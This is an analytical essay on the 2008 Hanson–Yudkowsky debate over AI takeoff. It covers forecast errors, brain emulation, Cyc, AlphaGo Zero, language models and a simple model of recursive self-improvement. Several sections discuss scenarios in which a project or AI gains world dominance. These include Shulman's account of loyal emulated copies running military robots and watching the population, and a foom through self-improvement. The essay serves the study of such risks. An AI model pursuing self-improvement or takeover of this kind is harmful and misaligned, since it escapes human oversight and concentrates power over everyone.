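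The same blog returned to the forecast in 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. Cotra had predicted spending and the price of computing well, and had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. Her large mistake was about algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She assumed it made training about 30% more efficient each year. According to figures from the research group Epoch, efficiency actually tripled each year.

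This mistake involved both trend-fitting and expert judgement. Cotra started from a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 program had halved every 16 months, about a 1.7-fold improvement a year. She slowed this to a halving every two to three years because she thought progress on narrow tasks would overstate progress towards a general AI. The original trend was already too slow, and her adjustment increased the error. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where people have already made the obvious gains, and matching an old image program was an easy task.

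Errors in a growth rate compound over time. The 2026 post compares an expected 3.6-fold yearly improvement, counting both hardware and algorithms, with an actual one of 10.7-fold. Over five years, the first gives about a 600-fold gain and the second about 140,000-fold. Crossing twelve orders of magnitude, roughly the distance Cotra's model had to cover, takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster. When John Crox put Epoch's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

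The post calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late because current forecasts are earlier, but those could also be wrong, so this doesn't yet show that 2030 is right. The errors in the growth rates are real, though. Her model had given less than a 10% chance of a date as early as the one forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety group Apollo Research, had criticised the model for using fixed values where it should have used ranges.

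Yudkowsky was right that the forecast would prove too slow, but the new approach to AI that he thought might overtake it hasn't appeared. The post finds that progress has mostly followed smooth, measurable trends, which is better for trend-fitting than he had expected. But in 2008 he had accepted trend-fitting for the period before recursive self-improvement had much effect. Epoch's figures, which cover 2020 to 2025, fall in that period, since the post says that recursive self-improvement has barely begun to have effects. Even in this period, one important trend changed. The length of the tasks that AI could complete began to grow faster around 2024, when developers let models use more computation while answering. Cotra's model didn't track task length, and human researchers caused the change.

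## Brain emulation or hand-coded AI: which comes first, and why it mattered

Hanson also relied on trends to guess that whole brain emulation would be the first kind of machine intelligence, and his most detailed account of a takeoff that nobody dominates is about emulations. Yudkowsky expected hand-coded AI to come first. Most of his argument for a foom concerns an AI that can read and rewrite its own code, which an emulated person couldn't easily do.

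### What an emulation needs

Emulating a brain would require a detailed scan, knowledge of how each kind of cell responds to signals from other cells, and a computer powerful enough to run the model, but not a theory of thinking.

Sandberg and Bostrom examined what emulating a human brain would take in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which had held a workshop on the subject in May 2007. The scanning they had in mind would destroy the brain by cutting preserved tissue into very thin slices, which electron microscopes would photograph. To follow the finest nerve fibres, they wanted an image point for about every 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres of tissue, or about 800 trillion points per cubic millimetre and about 10²¹ for a human brain.

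The images show where cells touch, but researchers would also have to work out how strongly each cell affects the next and how that changes with experience. The computing power needed depends on how much of this detail matters. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10¹⁸ operations a second if a neuron does little more than fire when its inputs add up, 10²² if the model must track electrical currents through each part of the cell, and 10²⁵ if it must track the cell's chemistry too. At the pace of Moore's law, computers would take about 35 years to get from the lowest figure to the highest.

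### Why they expected different things

Hanson forecast that emulation would arrive between 2028 and 2068. He based this on trends in the technology that he could extrapolate, while progress on hand-coded AI had been slow. Sandberg and Bostrom similarly thought that people could reach emulation by extending existing technology, but they didn't think this was true of AI. Their support isn't entirely independent, because Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, lists Hanson among the workshop participants who contributed to their roadmap.

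Yudkowsky gave less of an argument about which would come first. When the subject came up on 3 December, he called it "a whole 'nother story" and moved on. Four days later, in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", he explained why he disliked building AI by copying a brain. He compared it to building a flying machine, which is hard if you know only that birds somehow fly and much easier once you understand lift. He accepted that copying would eventually work, but thought it appealed to people mainly because it let them avoid working out what intelligence is.

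Hanson replied that some systems are just "a mass of details", and that the record of great insights in AI wasn't encouraging. Yudkowsky guessed at Jane Street in 2011 that about ten more major insights were needed. He also thought the brain was too badly designed to be worth imitating, since people fail simple logic puzzles.

This is a reason to prefer hand-coded AI, but a weak reason to expect it soon, because nobody can tell when ten unknown insights will arrive. Hanson's trends are a better basis for predicting a date, but they cover only two of the three things an emulation needs. Scanners and computers had been improving steadily, but there was no comparable graph for how well people could model cells.

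### From the first investors to a new economy

Hanson published "Emulations Go Foom" on 22 November 2008. He wanted to explore the social and economic effects of emulation, which the workshop had left out, according to a page on the Alignment Forum. He called the emulations "bots".

Hanson argued that a bot has little direct use if it costs more to run than any human wage, even allowing for its speed. But the exclusive right to make one cheaper than most workers would be worth many trillions of dollars, so a trillion-dollar project with a 1% chance of success might be good for society. He doubted that anyone could persuade investors to pay that much, because too many clever-looking people make crazy claims. Once such an attempt cost less than a billion dollars, he expected dozens of groups to try.

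In Hanson's scenario, each group would first try to make an accurate emulation, whatever it cost to run. Most would fail within a decade, since few investors put up with ten years of losses, and their failures would show others what to avoid. Eventually one group would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative, and the news would attract enormous investment. If there were many workable methods, rivals might have to start again to copy the successful one. Hanson couldn't imagine there being many such methods, so he thought the leader could hardly be much more than a year ahead.

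The leader would then try to make its bot cheaper by simplifying the model in many ways and checking that the bot stayed sane. Hanson expected costs to fall quickly by several orders of magnitude, after which further savings would be harder to find. A few would come from important insights but most from small improvements. Some project would start selling bots once they cost much less than the wages of a profession whose members it could scan. Selling might let secrets out, but the revenue would be too tempting to refuse. Regulators and customers might still take months or years to accept bots, so the first group to make a working emulation might not be the first to sell one or to make one really cheap.

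Bots would then work on better bots and computer chips, and many would run faster than people. Before long they and their owners would dominate the world economy, which would settle into a faster rate of growth. The leading company might earn trillions, and the leading country might become as dominant as Britain once was. But Hanson couldn't see how anyone would get far enough ahead to take over the world unless there was already a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

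Yudkowsky could accept that someone might emulate a whole bird without understanding flight, but he doubted that they could then make the emulation thousands of times more efficient without understanding how it worked. He thought anyone who could do that to a mind could also upgrade it. Hanson answered that the first emulation would probably include far more detail than it needed. The range in Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates makes this plausible. A project that modelled the chemistry of every cell and then found it could leave the chemistry out would cut the computing it needed by a factor of a thousand without making the mind any smarter.

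Yudkowsky also thought developing emulations would involve torture and murder, since the project would run and discard damaged minds. Hanson said he saw nothing obviously wrong with experimenting on an emulation that had volunteered.

### Engineers who can be copied

Carl Shulman replied the same day in "Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff", where he considered what happens when an emulated engineer first becomes cheaper than a human one. The project could then stop hiring. It could run one copy at high speed until that copy had learned a new subject, then make as many copies of it as the project's computers could hold. A few thousand people of mixed ability had been making good progress, and millions of copies of the best of them could now continue the work. Better software would let the same machines run more researchers, and Shulman modeled this feedback with an equation whose result depends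 on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

The project would need a great many computers. Shulman thought any government that learned of it would take it over and give it a large share of the country's server farms. A project that stayed hidden could earn money by anonymously selling music, books and computer games online. It could also use promises or threats to win over a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who controlled server farms.

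Hanson had said that only a world government or a powerful cartel could produce a ruler. Shulman answered that copying makes cartels easy. Members of an ordinary cartel are tempted to cheat each other because they have separate interests, but copies of one person start with the same aims. A project could choose people for their loyalty as well as their skill, test their copies however it liked, and keep using the ones that passed. If the copies' values began to drift, it could restore an earlier saved version. Shulman imagined a national project using such copies to run military robots, watch the population and improve themselves, until it had no effective rival anywhere.

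Hanson thought a project run for profit would choose to emulate people who would stay sane as bots and could earn high wages, and that such people were unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He noted that twins fight and that groups of ideologues split into factions. He admitted that an economically powerful Stalin might run the kind of project Shulman described. Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood what was happening would leave it to a private firm. He also thought that people with ordinary politics might form a cartel if they expected the alternative to be worse.

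Hanson was right that copies would start to disagree once they had led separate lives, but Shulman's proposal to restore them from saved versions avoids much of this problem. Restoring a copy erases what it has learned since the save. This matters little if its job was to write software, because the software remains. It matters more in long research, where much of the value is in what the researcher has learned. A project could easily keep a loyal workforce for short tasks, but would have more trouble keeping one that was both loyal and steadily more expert.

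Loyalty also affects how long a lead lasts. Shulman pointed out that companies such as Google and the investment firm Renaissance keep some technical secrets for months or longer. The Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism, but it kept its secrets better from the Nazis. Hanson said he had never claimed that secrets are impossible to keep, only that human projects leak far more to each other than early humans did to chimpanzees. That comparison is surely right, but it doesn't establish whether a project's secrets leak within a month or within two years.

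### Are your own engineers really cheaper?

Hanson told Shulman that his argument rested on "a basic economic confusion". Selling something for more than it costs makes you rich, he said, but being rich doesn't make you better at finding new ways to get richer. Yudkowsky answered that a project with the cheapest emulations would have the cheapest researchers, so it could make still cheaper emulations. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost, the value of what you give up by using something one way instead of another.

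Suppose an emulated engineer costs $5 an hour to run, and a human engineer of the same ability earns $100. The project could rent the emulated engineer out for nearly $100 an hour, and it gives up that income whenever it uses the engineer itself. Its research therefore costs about as much as that of a rival who hires someone for $100. Yudkowsky said the project was getting its engineers wholesale and the rival retail. Hanson replied that if buying from yourself were such an advantage, firms would form huge cooperatives to do it, whereas conglomerates usually work better after being split up.

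Shulman said he knew the economics but that it didn't apply here. He argued that the first project to make cheap emulations would be the only one that knew how, so it would get far more from each dollar it spent on research. It also couldn't rely on the law to protect its invention. If selling emulations revealed the design, competitors would soon drive the price down, so the project would do better to improve them in private first. Yudkowsky added that many companies keep their code secret and sell services based on it.

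That last remark also helps Hanson, because a project that can rent out engineers over the internet without revealing the software gives up income when it uses them itself. But a sole supplier doesn't give up $100 for each one. Renting out a million engineers would lower the price of all of them, so the last few thousand might add almost nothing to its income, and it might as well set them to research. Hanson's objection is therefore strong when several projects have emulations to rent, but much weaker when only one does. It depends on rivals being close behind, which is what he was trying to show.

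The economist James Miller partly supported Hanson, arguing that a firm without cheap emulations could still raise all the money it wanted if investors expected it to eventually make a profit. Shulman answered that lenders would have to believe the courts could make borrowers repay, and a project more powerful than the courts could ignore its debts. Even a well-funded rival would have little time to catch up if the leader's engineers thought a thousand times faster than people, because they would do more than 80 years of thinking in a month.

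### An arms race with plenty of warning

Miller told a different story in "Billion Dollar Bots", also on 22 November. Someone would make the first bot for the prestige, even at a large loss. A group with $300 million could rent computers when others weren't using them, so it might have the use of about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours. The bot would be slow, perhaps needing ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. But everyone would then know that bots were possible and would expect Moore's law to make them cheap.

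By Miller's figures, a bot that thinks at human speed would need about $30 billion of hardware. Reducing that to $30,000 would take about twenty doublings of computing power per dollar, or thirty years at the pace of Moore's law. If simpler models need a thousandth of the computing power, it would still take fifteen years.

Miller expected governments to spend trillions in the meantime on projects like the one that built the atomic bomb. He described a prisoner's dilemma in which the American and Chinese militaries might both want to slow down and make sure that bots were friendly, but each would gain by taking chances to get there first, whatever the other did. He hoped America would be so far ahead that China wouldn't try to compete, but he thought China was growing too fast for that.

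Hanson replied that there need not be a "race" to "win", and that Miller was assuming people would behave as if they were in a total war. Miller asked him to consider what the mathematician John von Neumann would do, who had wanted to attack the Soviet Union first.

Miller's version gives more reason to worry about recklessness than about one project outgrowing the world. Shulman's scenario requires a project to surprise everybody, but in Miller's the great powers can watch the cost fall for years and spend trillions to keep up. They might all cut corners on safety and still finish at about the same time.

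### How far the answer depends on the route

Hanson's estimate of less than 1% was for a hand-coded AI, and he thought emulation made a sudden takeover less of a concern. On 7 December he gave two reasons. Emulations would run on computers too, so a hand-coded AI would have less of a speed advantage over them. And people could model AIs on emulated brains, which would make it easier to give them human values. His argument that rivals would be close behind also depended on emulation, because it assumed there are only a few ways to emulate a brain. Someone designing a mind from scratch might use a method nobody else had thought of.

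By 2011, however, Hanson saw a way emulation could bring more abrupt change. At Jane Street he said that a nearly correct emulation is useless, while a correct one works as well as a person and can be copied. Yudkowsky compared this to dialing a telephone number, where getting 90% of the digits right doesn't reach 90% of the person. If computers were already cheap when the first emulation worked, its makers could quickly run a great many copies. Hanson called this a real scenario of the kind Yudkowsky worried about, but thought it relatively unlikely because he expected computing to still be expensive.

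He also thought it mattered which technology was ready last. If it was scanning, a large consortium would probably form to do the final scan, and nobody would be surprised. If it was cell modelling, the breakthrough would be harder to predict and so more disruptive.

Yudkowsky was less impressed by emulations. He called them "people in silicon instead of carbon" and said Hanson's scenario was more of the same but faster. Shulman doubted that the two routes would stay separate for long. He asked whether Hanson couldn't build a superhuman AI in a month if he could first do a hundred years of study in eight hours and then run a million copies of himself a thousand times faster than normal. The copies would do about 80 million years of work in that month. Hanson had said that improving minds would be very hard even for a society of emulations, but that such a rich society might manage it. If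 Shulman is right, a world that reaches emulation first would face the question of hand-coded AI again almost immediately.

In "If Uploads Come First" (1994), Hanson argued that copying emulated people would be so cheap that their numbers would grow until wages fell almost to the cost of running them. In the 2008 exchange, Shulman discussed what might happen to emulations who could no longer pay for their computers, which partly concerns property and revolt. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes a society of emulations. Most are copies of fewer than a thousand people, they live and work in dense cities of computers, and the economy doubles every month or so. Ordinary people live off their investments. Hanson thought this period might last only a year or two of calendar time before something else replaced it.

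### Where emulation stands now

Nobody is close to emulating a person. In 1986 researchers published an almost complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of a worm with 302 neurons. In 2024 the FlyWire project published one for an adult fruit fly, which has about 139,000 neurons and some 50 million connections. A human brain has around 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. In 2025 the MICrONS project mapped a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, after recording the activity of many of its cells in the living mouse. The piece contains about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections, and a whole mouse brain is several hundred times larger.

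A wiring diagram is also not yet an emulation. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues modelled the fly's brain by giving every neuron the same simple rule for when to fire. Their model correctly predicted which neurons take part when a fly tastes sugar and begins to feed. This gives some support to the view that an emulation may not need fine detail, but feeding is a simple response, and the model couldn't learn. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, a review of progress since the Oxford roadmap, gives the recording of live neural activity as much attention as wiring and simulation. Carboncopies says another group plans to publish a revised roadmap.

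Computing has moved faster. In 2022 the American supercomputer Frontier passed 10¹⁸ operations a second, the speed Sandberg and Bostrom estimated a brain emulation would need at the simplest of their three levels of detail. If that level is enough, computers are already fast enough, but the scans and the cell models are still missing. This is closer to the order that worried Hanson in 2011 than to the one he expected.

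Meanwhile, machine learning has produced systems that write programs and hold conversations on almost any subject. They are hand-coded only in the sense that people design the network and how it learns. Most of what they can do comes from training on huge amounts of human writing, though how much of their ability comes from that content rather than from the architecture is a separate argument. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky had listed ways people hoped to build AI without understanding it, including running the best neural networks on a supercomputer as powerful as a brain.

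In the years just after the debate, Hanson still expected emulation to come first. In 2011 he thought it was the most likely way for the contents of our heads to end up in computers. In *The Age of Em* he reported asking experienced AI researchers how far their own fields had come in twenty years. They typically said 5–10% of the way to human ability, which at the same pace would mean two to four centuries in all. The researchers may have judged the past correctly, but Hanson's calculation assumed a constant pace, and machine learning has advanced much faster since 2016.

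## Content or architecture: what makes a mind capable

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about where a mind's ability comes from, and the success of language models bears on that question. They distinguished a mind's architecture (its general design and way of learning) from its content (the knowledge and skills it holds). If ability is mostly content, a small team working alone could hardly collect the enormous number of facts and skills it needs in a few weeks. But if a few insights into architecture are enough, the team that finds the last of them might suddenly get far ahead of everyone else.

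### Lenat's lesson from Eurisko

Hanson defended content on 1 December 2008 in "I Heart Cyc", a chapter of the ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky had just praised Eurisko and said that its author, Douglas Lenat, had then wasted his life on Cyc. Hanson thought anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take seriously what Lenat had learned from it.

Lenat had concluded that Eurisko stalled because it knew too little. He thought that a system learns faster the more it knows, so a program that starts with almost no knowledge makes little progress. People therefore had to enter common sense by hand until the system knew enough to read, ask questions and learn for itself. Cyc was his attempt to do this. It stores facts as links between named items, such as a person and an occupation, and a reasoning program draws conclusions from long chains of these links.

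Hanson quoted a 1993 passage in which Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha argued that content was the bottleneck. They wrote that adjusting a program's architecture, implementation and representation would bring only limited progress, and that somebody would eventually have to supply the content. They changed Cyc's code only when the program couldn't handle a new kind of fact.

Hanson found this reasonable. He knew people had criticised many of Cyc's choices, including its reliance on logic, its focus on answering questions instead of acting, and its secrecy. But he thought no other collection of knowledge came close in size, scope and integration. If knowledge mattered nearly as much as Lenat believed, Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's facts and translate them into their own formats. He also pointed out that if people overrated architecture, a foom driven by better architecture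 was less likely. Cyc seemed to hold only a small fraction of common sense, so he saw little reason to expect human-level AI soon.

Yudkowsky thought almost nothing in Cyc was knowledge. He suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random string of letters and seeing what it could still do. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would play just as well. Cyc might still count, but the rest would be links between labels that meant something only to the people reading them. It also had no way to handle probabilities, make decisions, sense anything or act. He said he wouldn't fear Cyc even if a million programmers worked on it with a computer the size of a moon.

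Hanson answered that people would fail the same test. If somebody replaced every word you spoke or heard with a random one, you could no longer hold a conversation, though you would know as much as before. Yudkowsky then compared Cyc unfavourably with a chimpanzee. A trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs for "Paris", "is the capital of" and "France" in the right order, but can't explain to it that Paris is the capital of France. Hanson said that computers already did many things chimpanzees couldn't. He added that answering encyclopedia questions might or might not be the best weak ability to start from.

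Yudkowsky objected to how Cyc got its facts, though he didn't deny that a mind needs them. Someone who reads that Paris is the capital of France can use this in ways nobody planned, because their brain connects it to other things they know. Cyc's programmers had to anticipate the useful connections or hope that the system could derive them by logic. If Yudkowsky was right, Cyc could keep gaining facts for decades without getting any closer to learning for itself.

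### A city or a car

In a 2010 post, Hanson joked about a "city-ularity", in which clever people discover a deep theory of cities and use the profits to take over the world. He thought nobody would ever find such a theory, because a city works well by getting many details right. At Jane Street in 2011, he said the same was true of minds. He argued that thousands of small things make New York a great city, and that someone who built a better-planned city in the desert would attract few residents. Yudkowsky thought intelligence was more like a car, a machine with a particular design that does a particular job.

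Yudkowsky's main evidence for a simple design was the size of the human genome. It holds about 750 megabytes, and he took at least 90% of that to be junk, which leaves at most 75 megabytes to specify the whole body, including the brain. That is less than a large piece of software, so he doubted that building a mind would take a thousand deep insights.

The genome limits how complicated the brain's starting design can be, but that limit doesn't apply to what a child learns in the twenty years after birth. A newborn has the whole genome and can do almost no economically useful work. Hanson made a similar point about employees at the trading firm, who were useful partly because they had learned particular jobs. Yudkowsky replied that the firm had to find very smart people before it could teach them.

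Yudkowsky also argued that we underestimate architecture because we never see it vary. If a piece of mental machinery needs ten genes, and each is present in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would inherit all ten. Evolution therefore can't maintain complicated machinery that some people have and others lack. Everyone we meet has much the same design, so we notice the differences in what they know. Chimpanzees have a slightly different design, and although they have plenty of skills, such as fishing for ants with a stick, they don't do better than people in any branch of science.

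Hanson credited the human advantage to accumulated culture rather than to better brain design. He said chimpanzees are useless in our workplaces partly because of temperament, since most animals won't take orders even when they can understand them. If someone improved the brains of a group of people and left them in a forest, he said, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much more to build on.

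That is a good argument against a clever mind in isolation, but Yudkowsky expected the AI to download what people already know from the internet and absorb it quickly. Hanson had allowed for something like this, saying that a machine would remain far behind us unless it could somehow inherit the contents of our heads. He didn't think one clever design would be enough to make that possible.

The crux was Yudkowsky's point that Hanson had to show both that content was important and that there was no "master trick" for learning or producing it. Yudkowsky's example was science, where one method spread to chemistry, biology and other subjects and produced specialised knowledge in each. Hanson replied that most innovation consists of small gains, such as the gradual improvement of locomotives. He thought science had needed enough people communicating with each other, not changes to their brains.

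The words "content" and "architecture" were never very precise. Hanson told Yudkowsky, "I will call most of that stuff 'content,' you might call it 'architecture'". If a mind's power came from a million little pieces, Hanson counted them as content, whatever they were. The size of the pieces was what mattered for a foom, as in their earlier argument over insights.

In a summary after the event, Hanson added that faster chips and self-modifying code didn't count as architectural insights, because every competing team would have them. He wrote that AI usually succeeds when falling hardware costs let people apply old methods "more vigorously", and that future superintelligences would get their abilities mainly from vast content and computing resources. By then he was less sure of Cyc, which he said might not have enough content yet, or might have the wrong content or format.

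### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. An earlier version, AlphaGo, had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016 after learning from records of human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* how the new program learned from only the rules.

AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which estimates how good each move in a position is and who will win. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead, and usually finds stronger moves than the network would have chosen alone. AlphaGo Zero plays games against itself this way, and DeepMind trains the network to predict the moves the search chose and the winner of each game. The improved network makes the search stronger, so the next games are better training data, and the cycle repeats.

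The program started with random moves and played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, which had trained for several months, and after three days it beat that version by 100 games to 0. DeepMind also trained a larger network for 40 days and 29 million games. It beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11. Elo ratings measure playing strength, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent has about a 75% chance of winning.

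| Version | Learned from human games | Hardware it played on | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | 176 graphics chips | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | 48 of Google's AI chips (TPUs) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | Yes | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days (2017) | No | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

Design clearly mattered. Silver and colleagues compared networks trained on the same games. A newer type of network added over 600 Elo points, and combining two networks into one added about 600 more. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, also gave most of the credit to the change of algorithm. The comparison between AlphaGo Zero and Master is probably the most useful for the argument over content, because Master had the same basic design but also learned from human games and used hand-built features. Master was over 1,100 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee, and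 dropping the human material added another 327. So human knowledge of Go had become, if anything, a slight handicap.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side. As he understood Hanson, accumulated human knowledge and a market in specialised components were supposed to prevent rapid gains. AlphaGo Zero discarded centuries of human Go knowledge and improved, and one laboratory built it with a simple design. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never coming close to beating a professional to playing far better than any human. This happened without any recursive self-improvement, and Yudkowsky admitted that it was faster than he would have predicted.

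Part of his case is weaker than it looks, because the four TPUs he mentioned were the machine AlphaGo Zero played matches on, and training took far more. At about 0.4 seconds a move and, say, 200 moves a game, one such machine would need about twelve years to play the 4.9 million training games. Finishing in three days would take roughly 1,500 machines. AlphaGo Zero still needed a huge amount of experience, which DeepMind generated by computation instead of collecting it from people, so its success is hard to credit to architecture alone.

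Hanson replied that the question was how fast one system's abilities could grow compared with the rest of the world's, across tasks about as varied as those in the whole economy. He said computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting lines to data. AlphaGo Zero was another, and he expected more. But most real software combines many tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually harder than finding the right tool. He didn't think one more simple tool was much evidence either way. In another post, he compared the Go programs to a firm's product, and a human-level AI to a whole nation's economy, which no single innovation changes much. He asked for data showing that AI software departs from this pattern.

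Go is unusually suited to learning without people. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and each game ends with a winner, so a program can practise millions of times and always find out how it did. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection. If Hanson's side now meant to assume that the real world contains facts even a very fast learner couldn't pick up quickly, he wanted them to write that assumption down and watch for evidence against it. In December 2017, DeepMind's *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* reported that a nearly identical algorithm, given only the rules of chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, had reached superhuman strength in all three. The method worked beyond Go, but chess and shogi share the features that make Go so easy to practise.

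### What language models add

When Hanson replied about AlphaGo Zero, a reader who leaned towards his side said one thing that would change their mind was evidence over a long period that AI systems could become more capable without becoming more complex. Language models have come close to meeting that condition.

Most large language models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. Developers train it by showing it text and adjusting it to predict what comes next. It learns to complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris", though nobody programmed in that fact. The same basic design also works for translation, programming, speech and images, so laboratories didn't need a separate module for each. This looks much like the simple core Yudkowsky expected, and learning by prediction looks like a single powerful method for acquiring content. Yudkowsky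 later wrote that he had been unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity general systems needed, and by how fast they improved with more computing power. He thought reality had turned out to be even further from Hanson's position than his own view was.

Hanson can point to the data the simple design needed. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because the rules of Go determine who has won, but most of what people talk about has no comparable rules. Language models therefore needed an enormous amount of human writing. More recently, developers have also trained them by trial and error on problems with answers a computer can check, mainly in mathematics and programming. This is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned, but developers apply it to models already trained on a great deal of text.

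Developers also doubled the computation in their machine-learning runs about every six months from 2012 to 2020, according to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which would be about a 65,000-fold increase. The Epoch figures that contradicted Cotra's forecast cover 2020 to 2025. Dividing their 10.7-fold yearly total by the threefold gain from better methods leaves about 3.6-fold a year for computing power, so it contributed only slightly more than better methods did.

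We can't tell from these figures how much of the progress came from data, because the gains attributed to better methods include computation saved by choosing better training text. We also can't tell whether the methods improved through a few large insights or many small ones. A threefold gain every year, with many laboratories contributing, seems more like the steady accumulation Hanson described, although the transformer was a fairly large step.

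Yudkowsky had expected hardware to matter much less. In 2008 he guessed that a mind about as smart as a person could run on a desktop computer of the time, or perhaps one from 1996. In his 2013 report he still expected AI to be mostly about algorithms, though he couldn't rule out a large agency using huge amounts of hardware from the beginning. The leading laboratories fit that exception rather well. His guess about the desktop may still be true of the best possible design, but it was a poor guide to how people would first build capable systems.

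Cyc had no part in this. By 2023 its company claimed 25 million hand-entered rules and facts, and still seemed to have customers, who liked being able to check how Cyc reached a conclusion. But machine learning had passed it at almost everything, and the leading AI systems didn't need its knowledge, which Hanson had expected serious projects to import.

### Why both sides can claim the same facts

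The code that defines and trains a language model is short compared with most commercial software, but the trained model is a list of billions of numbers or more that nobody wrote or fully understands. People who judge complexity by the code will agree with Yudkowsky that there is a simple core, while those who judge it by the numbers will agree with Hanson that there are a million little pieces. The argument over the brain had the same ambiguity, because Yudkowsky measured the genome, which corresponds to the code, while Hanson was considering the well-stocked adult mind, which corresponds to the trained model.

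Whether one project could leap ahead depends more on who knows the method and what it costs to use. Yudkowsky was right that a general way of learning could take in human knowledge quickly, but the method gave nobody a lead because it was public. Google published the transformer, and the idea of training neural networks is decades older. The main expenses have been computing power, data and many small improvements, which several companies could afford. The record of language models doesn't rule out a future insight that stays secret or needs little hardware.

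Yudkowsky had the better case on Cyc in the 2008 posts, and Hanson's posts have held up less well than his later statements. In "I Heart Cyc," Hanson defended having people enter facts by hand, which has failed as a route to general AI. His prediction about old methods and more hardware has held up best, but it dates from 2011. Lenat's idea that knowing more makes learning faster has also held up better than Cyc, since a language model that has read widely can often pick up a new task from a few examples. Lenat was wrong, though, that people would have to write the initial knowledge themselves.

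Yudkowsky's 2008 posts did not forecast language models either. He expected AI to have a simple core that its designers understood. Laboratories instead succeeded with large neural networks, which he had listed among the ways to build AI without understanding it.

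## Whether self-improvement compounds or meets diminishing returns

Each improvement an AI makes to itself has two effects on the next one. The AI becomes a better researcher, but it has also used up a discovery, and the remaining ones may be harder to find. In 2008 Yudkowsky expected the first effect to be larger, Hanson expected the second to be, and neither could measure them. Shulman's guest post on brain emulation, in the ebook by Hanson and Yudkowsky, contains a short model that makes the question more precise. The model's answer depends on almost the same quantity that economists who study AI now estimate.

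### Shulman's equation

Shulman imagined a project that sets its emulated engineers to work on cheaper emulations. He wrote s for the project's stock of knowledge, which he measured in researcher-years spent so far. The hardware h is the amount of computing the project has, and the efficiency e is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project has h × e researchers, so it adds h × e researcher-years of knowledge every year:

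ds/dt = h × e(s)

Efficiency depends on knowledge, because the researchers are improving the software they run on. Shulman didn't say how. The simplest assumption is that e grows as some power r of s, so that each doubling of knowledge brings r doublings of efficiency. The equation then becomes

ds/dt = c × s^r

where c is larger if the project has more hardware. The table shows what happens if s starts at 1 and c is 1 a year.

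| Time | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 3 years | 10 | 20 | 98 |
| 4 years | 19 | 55 | 3,125 |
| 5 years | 32 | 148 | infinite |

At r = 1, knowledge doubles about every eight months indefinitely. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the one before. At r = 1.2, each takes 13% less time, and infinitely many doublings fit into five years, though something the equation leaves out would stop any real project before then. After one year the three projects still look much alike, so an observer would have trouble telling early on which one they were watching.

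This gives some support to Yudkowsky's claim that a self-improving AI would either stall or foom, because only r = 1 gives steady doubling. But growth looks steady for a long time when r is close to 1. After five years, knowledge has grown 117-fold at r = 0.98 and 194-fold at r = 1.02, and even at r = 1.02 it takes fifty years to reach infinity. At r = 0.8, knowledge still grows 32-fold in five years, so that project hasn't really stalled either.

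Shulman also claimed, correctly, that steady doubling needs a very specific relationship between efficiency and knowledge, but he was wrong that each amount of hardware needs a different one. If e is proportional to s, knowledge doubles steadily whatever h is, and ten times the hardware makes the doubling time ten times shorter. The relationship would have to change only to keep the doubling time the same. For any r, multiplying the hardware by ten makes knowledge grow along the same path ten times faster. With ten times the hardware, the project with r = 0.8 would grow 32-fold in six months, which most people would call an explosion, even though each doubling would still take longer than the last.

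Hardware therefore affects the speed of progress but can't turn diminishing returns into increasing ones, unless r depends on the amount of hardware. Extra hardware may also help less than the equation implies, because researchers working at the same time duplicate each other's work.

### Brains, chess and chips

Yudkowsky looked to the evolution of brains for evidence of how quickly improvements become harder to find. In "Recursive Self-Improvement", on 1 December 2008, he called natural selection the one well-known process that had produced thinking algorithms, and said it seemed to have improved brains fairly smoothly over hundreds of millions of years. If, as he thought, natural selection is an optimizer of roughly constant strength, the difficulty of finding better brains can't have risen very quickly. He also allowed for "roughness", meaning that a search may pass through a long easy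 stretch and then a hard one, or the reverse.

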